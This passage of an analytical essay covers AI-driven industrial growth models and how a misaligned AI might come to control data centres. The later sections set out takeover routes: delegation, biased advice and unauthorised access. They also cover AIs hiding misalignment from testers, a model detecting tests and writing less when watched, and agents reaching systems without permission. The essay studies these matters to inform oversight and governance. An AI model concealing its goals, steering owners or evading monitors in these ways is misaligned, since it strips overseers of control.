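| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Construction delays | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| People consuming part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two columns. It would grow much faster than today's economy because it could reinvest nearly everything it produces. Today people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and extra factories wouldn't help much without extra workers to run them.

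Construction delays matter more the faster an economy grows. In a one-industry version, capital that produces r times its own value each year, with a delay of τ years before new capital starts work, grows at:

g = r × e^(−gτ)

If r is 0.8, the economy doubles in about 10 months with no delay and in 17 months with a delay of one year. Binder's figures assume an average delay of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Since builders use materials throughout a project, an average delay of six months corresponds to roughly a year of construction.

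In his technical write-up, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1 at today's operating hours. Growth would still be very fast, but people would have almost twice as long to react. His article therefore overstates the result when it says that the increase would not affect growth significantly.

Binder also considers how producers might change their methods. Factories without people would need no offices or payroll departments, and cheap robot labour would make older methods that used many workers and little machinery attractive again, even those from 1947. With such changes, he estimates a doubling time of four to eight months. This estimate is less certain because several of the adjustments extrapolate far beyond the conditions in which economists measured them.

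### Starting from today's economy

All these rates apply to an economy that already has the right proportions for maximum growth, unlike today's. In that economy, machinery would make up 17% of output, 16 times its present share.

The two-industry economy shows why that slows the start. Suppose it begins by producing $40 of machines and $100 of electricity a year, with $64 of the electricity going to homes. It has $240 of machines, and $24 of them wear out each year, so only $16 of the $40 it makes are additional. Half of that $16 has to go to power stations to maintain the supply to homes. In the first year, machine-making grows by 20% and electricity by only 4%. Electricity output takes six years to double but only 2.6 years to double again, because by then the economy has enough machine-making capacity.

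Binder finds the same pattern with 71 broader industries in the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He uses the output of utilities, mainly electricity, as his best single measure of the economy's size. With a half-year construction delay and half of output reinvested, utility output doubles in 4.3 years and again in another 2.3. With a one-year delay and only 30% reinvested, the first doubling takes nearly seven years. When factories run day and night, the number of robots grows from almost none to more than 20 million by about the fourth year.

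In this model, an imaginary planner chooses the investments and always takes the fastest route. *Typical properties of optimal growth in the Von Neumann expanding model* explains that the best path for such a planner stays close to the path of maximum balanced growth for much of the way, whatever the planner's final goal. Results of this kind are called turnpike theorems. Real investors follow prices, make mistakes and sometimes all build the same thing, so Binder's figure of four to five years is closer to a fast case than to a forecast of what markets would do.

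He also has a simpler model of private investors who start a fully automated sector and keep feeding it money. If they invest a share s of national output each year, and a dollar of yearly output requires k dollars of capital, the time until the sector matches the rest of the economy is:

T = (1/g) × ln(1 + gk/s)

Because s is inside a logarithm, the amount invested has little effect on how soon the economy doubles. Investing 13% of output, roughly what Americans now invest in physical capital, doubles the economy in about five years. Investing 0.1% doubles it in about twelve. For the United States, 0.1% is around $30 billion a year, or about 4% of what the four hyperscalers are spending in 2026. If the technology worked, a few companies could start the process without public money or much public debate. But this version assumes that money can always buy the right machines, which isn't true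 for the first few years in the more detailed model.

### Objections to rapid growth

Both models assume an AI that can already do the work. They describe what would follow from full automation, but not when or whether it will happen. When Vasco Grilo reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), he commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little information about its likelihood. Binder largely concedes this, writing that a forecast of slow growth amounts to a forecast that full automation won't happen, and that this may be right.

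The same assumption explains much of the disagreement among economists. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares forecasts ranging from Daron Acemoglu's, of about 1% extra American output in total over ten years, to 30% or more a year. Binder says the low figure comes from assuming that AI stays at roughly its 2023 abilities. Between these extremes, RAND has modelled an economy that grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster with AI agents than with AI kept as a tool. These forecasts are for the value of output, whereas Binder measures physical production, so they are not directly comparable.

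Suppose instead that AI can do most physical work but not all of it. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of people. The production function in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) gives a more general version. If machines do a share I of tasks, and e (between 0 and 1) measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, then adding machines without limit raises output to at most:

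(1 − I)^(−1/(1 − e)) times what people could produce alone

If machines can do 95% of tasks (I = 0.95) and tasks cannot substitute for each other, output can reach at most 20 times its starting level, which is Binder's figure. If the elasticity of substitution, e, is 0.5, the limit is 400 times. If machines can do half the tasks and there is no substitution, output only doubles. So Binder's reply works well only if few tasks are left for people. It also assumes that people can learn the remaining jobs and will move to where those jobs are. Jakub Growiec's *Automation, Partial and Full* similarly concludes that human work remains the bottleneck until automation is complete.

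This answer creates a problem for the reply to the objection. If an economy can grow twentyfold while people still do 5% of the work, investors have no urgent reason to automate that 5%. They could build an enormous physical base that would still stop running without people, and if they were guided only by profit, they might leave the last human jobs in place through more than four doublings of the economy.

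Slow adoption is another reason for doubt. Binder answers that it can only delay the explosion, and that a few years hardly matter when nobody knows whether the necessary AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He expects AI workers to spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or railways, since they can fit into existing workplaces. His answer may be fair for the distant future, but the delay would be part of the intervention window, and Lee's example of the delivery robots suggests it could last quite a few years.

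Regulation could delay construction or ban it. In Binder's model, delays alone would not slow growth much. Even if new buildings took around four years to construct, an economy running day and night would double in under a year and a half, before allowing for consumption and costlier resources. Bans would do more, but he doubts they would last, because investors could move to a neighboring state if one American state prohibited the robots, and a country that held back would fall behind its rivals. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* lists the instability of such bans among the main topics of the interview. The argument is strongest for ordinary factories and weaker for advanced chips, which a permissive country would still need, because governments that control the few suppliers of chipmaking machines could block sales to it.

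Machine tools, the machines that cut and shape parts for other machines, may also be scarce. Binder agrees that they would be in short supply at first, which is one reason his first doubling takes several years. He expects investors to bid up machinery prices and construction wages, making physical goods more expensive before they get cheaper. High prices would bring idle factories back into use and might draw more people into factory work for a while.

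Chip production might be harder to expand. Readers of his write-up suggested that the long lead times of semiconductor plants could hold back the whole process. Binder replied that chips make up too small a share of the necessary capital to be the main limit in balanced growth. He doubted that they would be during the transition either, but admitted that he hadn't looked in detail and that his broad industry categories might hide the problem. They might well hide it, because a 2017 average for American industry is weak evidence of how quickly ASML could build more lithography machines, and input-output tables record purchases but not the tacit knowledge that chipmakers rely on.

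Natural resources look less likely to stop growth. Mining is only about 1% of output, so even much more expensive ore would have little effect. Oil is the exception, because growing the economy fourfold would use up most of what remains. Replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power, or with solar panels and batteries, would lengthen the doubling time to around a year and a half in Binder's model. But his solar case includes only four hours of storage, and he agreed with a reader that this isn't enough.

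This growth also requires enough demand for the output. One reader asked who would buy a new car every other day. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical production, which leaves room for about three doublings before demand runs short. Beyond that, growth would probably depend on governments competing for military power, or on AI systems that have their own uses for the factories.

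### How today's investment compares with the models

The hyperscalers' willingness to borrow for data centres supports Binder's assumption that capital would flood in. Construction times are also close to what he assumes. OpenAI's first building at Abilene took 16 months. By his method, that is an average delay of about eight months, compared with the six he assumes.

Electricity is the slowest major industry to expand in Binder's model, and it is already delaying data centres. Real projects may take longer than the model predicts, because the detailed construction times in his third part leave out order backlogs for turbines and transformers. He excludes the backlogs because time spent in a queue is not part of the time it takes to build the equipment. That makes sense for an economy in balanced growth, but investors starting today would have to wait in the queue.

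Most of the boom's money is going into data centres, which are a small part of automating physical production in both models. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, data centres account for 0.5% of output and robots for 1.4%, while construction and machinery together account for more than a third. Hyperscalers could double their spending on chips several times without building the steelworks and machine-tool plants that such an economy needs.

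The payback calculations have even less support. AgiBot's robots sell for about $30,000, the price in Binder's calculation, or less. If they could do $262,800 of work a year, factories would be buying every one, but factories and warehouses took fewer than a fifth of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026. Buyers evidently value the robots' labour at far less than the figure used in the models, as one would expect before the necessary AI exists. Repeat orders from factories, followed by a jump in orders for machine tools, would be much better evidence that investors had begun automating physical production than rising shipments would be.

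## Who controls the infrastructure

Even if investors paid for everything a misaligned AI would need, the AI would own none of it. Companies own the sites, people run them, and governments can cut off their power or seize them. The reply's fourth premise, that a misaligned AI could come to control the physical base, therefore needs an explanation of how the AI would gain control. The fifth premise, that it could do so without showing hostile intent, depends a good deal on that explanation.

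Several parties usually share control of a data centre campus. At Abilene, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. An AI that ran all of OpenAI's software could use the chips, but Oracle could still take them back and the grid operator could cut the power. To control the campus, the AI would have to win over, deceive or replace several organisations.

### Three ways control could pass

Owners might delegate control of their infrastructure to an AI. A cloud company could let an AI decide which jobs run on which chips, when to order spare parts and which contractor to hire, because the AI did these things faster than the company's managers. A misaligned AI would not have to hide its actions, since the owner had asked for them, and would only have to do good work and conceal its goals.

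People could see from job cuts, contracts and software permissions that owners were handing work to an AI. But owners would give a trustworthy AI the same work, so nobody could tell from this alone that something was wrong. A better sign would be whether the company could still run the site without the AI, which it could test by switching the AI off for a day and letting the staff take over. If nobody remembered how to run the site, the company would still own it but would have lost much of its control.

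Owners might also keep the final decision but come to depend on an AI's advice. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues expect companies to give AI a growing part in decisions about investment, hiring and suppliers. An AI adviser can steer a company without breaking any rules. If it recommended building another data centre, the advice might be sound, and the AI would have to hide only its real reason for giving it.

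A misaligned AI that biased its advice toward building more would leave a pattern in that advice. Its forecasts of demand might always turn out too high, or an unrelated model given the same figures might recommend something else. In 2026 such a bias would have been very hard to spot, because executives already had many reasons of their own to build as much as they could.

The third route is unauthorised access to computers. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* (2026) reports that AI agents repeatedly reached outside systems without permission in 2026, and that OpenAI informed more than 100 organisations about such activity by its own agents. An AI that takes this route has to hide its activity for as long as it needs the machines. Owners might notice unexplained network traffic, or chips drawing power when no job is scheduled.

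Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worries in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet. That would be a disaster, but it would not be the kind of control the reply depends on, because someone who finds an intruder in a data centre can cut the power, and the intruder has no claim on next year's chips. Delegation and advice would give an AI much firmer control and require less hiding, so they fit the fifth premise much better than a break-in does.

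All three routes still require a misaligned AI to conceal its goals. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that a clever misaligned AI might realise it was misaligned and hide this until hiding no longer mattered, so ordinary testing would not catch the problem. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes some evidence that testing is getting harder. Outside testers found that OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a test. When they told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote much less. Both results weaken the methods people would use to find out whether Astra has hidden goals, though neither shows that it does. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't say whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it.

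### Losing influence without a hostile plan

Kulveit and his co-authors also describe how people could lose control even if no AI is plotting anything. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because both need people's work. This second reason is easy to overlook because no society has ever managed without human work.

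In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and workers receive about 60% of income. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their labour. Similarly, a government that depends on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to keep them reasonably content, and it would have much less reason if its revenue came mainly from taxes on AI companies' profits.

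AI that did most work better and more cheaply would take away the second source of influence and weaken the first, since a strike has no force when the employer can do without the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues expect several pressures to push companies this way:

- Firms that insist on close human oversight would decide more slowly, and might lose business to firms that don't.
- A company can copy an AI worker for the price of the computing, while a person takes years to train.
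- Minimum wages, safety standards and payroll taxes apply to human workers and have few equivalents for AI.
- People and firms stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which makes the replacement more likely.

People might try to protect themselves through politics, but companies that profit from replacing them could spend some of the profit on lobbying and changing public opinion. In the milder outcome, people stay rich but lose their influence, while more and more economic activity goes into vast computing infrastructure that serves no human purpose. In the worse outcome, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people can't afford necessities.

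This supports the reply in two places. It fills the gap in the fourth premise by explaining that owners would hand over control for the same ordinary reason they built the data centres. It also makes the fifth premise easier to satisfy, because an AI that gains power through normal business has no hostile act to conceal.

But this argument is different from the reply and would still stand if the reply failed. The reply is about misaligned AIs that wait for their chance, so reliable methods for finding and correcting such AIs would answer it. Kulveit and his co-authors think people could lose their influence even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted. This may not be a takeover in the usual sense, since people would agree to most of the steps. They would lose bargaining power slowly, with no identifiable moment when it became too late to intervene.

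The argument depends on AI replacing people in almost every kind of work, but companies have hardly begun to automate physical jobs. In Binder's case, an economy grows twentyfold while people do the last 5% of tasks, so those people would still have wages and the ability to strike. Oversight also puts a company at a competitive disadvantage only where profit margins are thin or speed matters a lot. AWS has high margins and waiting customers, so it could pay many human reviewers without losing much. And if one bad decision by an AI can waste a $30 billion campus, a cautious company may do better than a fast one. Kulveit and his co-authors predict that decision-makers who resist will eventually be replaced by those who don't. That is plausible for a share-trading firm but much less certain for a company that builds power stations.

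### Few sites and few suppliers

The boom has also given people leverage they would not have if AI ran on millions of scattered office computers. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, reports that in May 2025 the United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters. The supply of new chips depends on a few companies, such as TSMC and ASML.

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains why computing is easier to govern than AI's other inputs. Large clusters need so much equipment that outsiders can detect them. Suppliers can refuse to deliver chips, whereas anyone can copy data or an algorithm. Inspectors can also count chips and measure what they can do.

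Governments can use this leverage without proving that any AI is misaligned. Just as a fire inspector can require sprinklers in a building that isn't on fire, a government could require manual shut-off switches, inspections or size limits as a condition of buying chips or joining the grid. The Texas pause worked this way, although its conditions had nothing to do with AI's goals.

Such rules address the fifth premise. An AI that hides its intentions can defeat people who are waiting for evidence, but a rule covering every data centre would apply to it however well it behaved. The rules could also take effect while the AI still depended on people for everything, because data centres are built before an AI becomes self-sufficient.

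*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that countries could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would put simple, single-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres and set up a separate data centre, trusted by both sides, where they could check records without exposing trade secrets. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes a system that engineers could quickly add to existing data centres.

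When a few companies own most of the chips, an AI that gained the trust of one of them would gain a large share of the world's computing power. Spreading the chips among many owners would make this harder, but it would also make the owners harder to regulate.

### Plan A

In July 2026, Kokotajlo and the rest of the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, published a plan for using this leverage, called Plan A. *AI 2040* describes the plan as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030, until 2040. The group puts the chance of something like it happening at 5–20%.

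Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how two governments that don't trust each other could make such a deal. They would first take joint control of new chips by telling the few designers and factories to sell only to licensed customers, and sending auditors to check. They would then find existing chips through sales records and the power use of large sites, and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres. Each side's inspectors could visit these centres, and monitoring devices would show what the chips were doing. Finally, the governments would set a common ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they would stop raising it at about the level of the best human experts, and spend roughly a decade using those systems to work on alignment.

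Rodriguez and Cox report an estimate that the monitoring would add 0.1–1% to the cost of a new data centre, or about $38 million to $380 million per gigawatt of IT power at Epoch's construction prices.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A expects governments to locate 98.5% of AI chips. Epoch's database covers less than half of the world's AI computing, so the plan relies heavily on sales records and inspectors. Chip makers had sold the equivalent of roughly 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. A country that hid 1.5% of that would have the equivalent of 300,000 H100s, enough to run 300,000 AI workers at one H100 each, or 30,000 at ten. Plan A calculates that a secret project of that relative size would need more than a decade to reach a dangerous lead. Scott Alexander, who wrote the Astral Codex Ten account, contributed some of Plan A's text and has recommended grants for monitoring technology,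 so he is not a neutral judge of whether it would work.

Under Plan A, construction would continue and the number of chips would keep growing throughout. Kokotajlo acknowledges the danger that, if the deal collapsed, both countries would race with far more computing power than they had at the start. To try to make the growth reversible, the plan includes arrangements for destroying any data centres built after the deal.

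Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes the risks of an arrangement in which America would put almost all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China. America's chips would stop unless China kept sending them encrypted permission to continue. China would put its data centres in Canada on the same terms. Each side's chip factories and robots would also be in zones that the other could easily destroy.

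The risk concerns an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and progress speeds up very quickly. By the AI Futures Project's estimate, ten times as much computing makes this about five times faster, so if total computing has grown C-fold:

speed-up = 5^(log₁₀ C)

Under Plan A, computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. An intelligence explosion would run 25 times faster than at the start if the deal collapsed in 2033, and about 600 times faster if it collapsed in 2040. One that would have taken a year at the start would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040, leaving people almost no time to react.

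Forethought therefore leans towards the opposite plan, in which governments ban the construction of new data centres and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better software. This plan has drawbacks, because more computing makes it possible to run large models that reason in readable text, and secret projects can obtain software discoveries more easily than buildings. But governments could allow construction later if they needed it, whereas they would find it very hard to demolish data centres that were already making money. This is also the only one of the two plans that would stop companies from building more of what a misaligned AI would need.

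*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes a different complaint, that Plan A describes in great detail how to make computing visible to governments but gives no procedure for deciding what to do with it. If inspectors report that a site has broken the rules, somebody still has to order the shutdown.

### Verified disclosure of how companies use their chips

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed a smaller first step that companies could take without a treaty. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how much of their computing goes to improving AI, to safety research and to serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. Lifland argues that almost any agreement to slow down requires these audited reports, because a company could otherwise break the rules on computers that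 nobody was watching.

A week later, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) set out the steps. A company would log every job on its chips, including who started it, which model it used and how many chip-hours it took. People and AI systems would classify each job by whether it helped make AI more capable. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an auditor would verify them.

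Companies could then agree to limit the share of their computing power they use to make AI more capable. Larsen and Dean estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They expect this delay to be too short to prevent a takeover on its own, and would use the year to arrange something more lasting.

Reports like these would help most against unauthorised access, because an AI's secret jobs would show up as unexplained chip-hours. They would do little about delegation or advice, because the owner would have approved those jobs. In a longer version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) say that a determined cheat could defeat the basic method, but that extra checks could limit the error to about 6%. On a one-gigawatt campus, 6% of the chips could run about 50,000 AI workers at one H100 each, or 5,000 at ten H100s each. Dean and Larsen also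 warn of conspiracies inside a company that its leaders don't know about. Since AI would do some of the classifying, an auditor would have to make sure that a misaligned model was not classifying its own work.

The proposal limits how companies use their chips but not how many they buy. In one illustration, the share of computing that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. A company that followed the proposal would then have more than twice as much computing to sell, so the cap might even help pay for further construction.

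### Whether owners and states would switch it off

Someone can accept that data centres are easy to find and still doubt that anyone would turn them off, because hospitals, banks, armies and millions of businesses might depend on them by the time the danger was clear.

Forethought questions whether a country would carry out Plan A's threat of destruction. Nuclear deterrence works because each side fears retaliation. Under Plan A, a country that caught the other cheating would have to attack, knowing that it would then lose its own data centres too. If it also destroyed the factories and robots to stop the other country from rebuilding quickly, most of the physical economy would be destroyed. China would have a further reason to hesitate. In 2040 it would have over half as much computing as America, but if both sides were left with only the chips in their reserves, it would have about a tenth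 as much.

The political pressure against destroying so much infrastructure would be enormous. Forethought points out that Nvidia has already persuaded the American government to remove export controls on its chips, and far more money would be at stake in this case. One fix it mentions is to build AI systems that bomb data centres without human approval when they detect cheating. That might make the threat believable, but it would give an AI the kind of power that people are trying to keep.

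Governments have accepted huge economic losses when a danger was obvious. In 2020, many closed much of their economies within weeks because of Covid-19. A patient misaligned AI would try to keep the danger from becoming that obvious, so this precedent is reassuring only if warning signs appear anyway or if rules take effect without them.

A data centre's owner can also switch off a suspect AI without switching off the data centre, by running an older model on the same chips. As Rodriguez points out, companies could stop making more powerful models tomorrow and people could still use ChatGPT as they do today. A hospital depends on having an AI that works, and may not care much which one. Dependence on AI is therefore a weaker obstacle to switching off a suspect model than it first seems, at least while an older model can still do the job and people, rather than the suspect AI, control the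 replacement.

A government might also decide the infrastructure was too valuable to leave under private control. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought the US government could take over the AI companies using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry. That would move control from one group of people to another. A government that wanted AI for military purposes could be even less willing than a company to turn it off.

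### What the pauses of 2026 stopped

Several companies slowed down in 2026, which gives some evidence of what owners will do when an AI worries them. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August and moved resources to safety. According to Rodriguez, the pause on its biggest training run lasted a few weeks. Anthropic wrote at the end of August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

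In September OpenAI paused again, this time halting both training and internal use of its most capable models, after a research model briefly gained internet access it was not supposed to have. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training and internal use resumed on 1 October, with tighter security.

These pauses count against the idea that owners are already unable to stop. OpenAI paused twice, even though it lost time to its rivals. But each pause followed behaviour that people had noticed, while the fifth premise concerns an AI that gives no warning signs. OpenAI also stopped its own work rather than a service that customers depended on, which would be harder to stop. Rodriguez explains that longer pauses are unlikely without rules that bind everyone, because a company that holds back can lose customers, investors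 and researchers to its competitors. In 2025 OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might relax its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections.

Employees and executives asked for such rules. In July more than 1,000 people at leading AI companies signed the Pacing the Frontier letter, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). In his September essay, Amodei called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and eventually coordination with authoritarian governments. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The physical limits he supported were on sales of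 advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk agreed with Amodei but thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new abilities from release. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and Trump has rejected a slowdown.

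The proposals have become more specific since October. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei listed five principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He said embedded evaluators had begun work at Anthropic, and that stopping AI development altogether was neither feasible nor desirable. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree not to develop models beyond a common limit until people could monitor them better. The limit would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. He did not suggest a number or a starting date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

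None of this appears to have slowed construction. In the quarter of OpenAI's pauses, Alphabet more than doubled its capital spending from a year earlier. OpenAI signed the lease for its Ohio campus in August, the month it first paused training. In a report responding to the employees' letter, the Institute for Progress (IFP) asked Congress to prepare for slowing automated AI research and to make sure that companies can build data centres in America. The Texas grid pause delayed new sites more than any of these measures did.

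Short pauses are a poor test of what a long one would do. A company that stops training for 11 days has no reason to cancel a building that will open in 2028, and much of the year's spending came from contracts already signed. If companies trained less for several years, they might need fewer chips. But with so many customers waiting for capacity, the hyperscalers would probably sell the spare computing rather than buy fewer chips.

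The next Congress could require owners to keep the ability to shut an AI down. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that large majorities in both chambers might support "kill switches", along with whistleblower protections and mandatory incident reporting. After the November elections the Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House of Representatives. Overriding a veto from Trump takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so a bill he opposed would need the support of 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. A kill-switch law would make it harder for an owner to delegate so much to an AI that nobody could take control back, though it would not reduce the amount of physical infrastructure.
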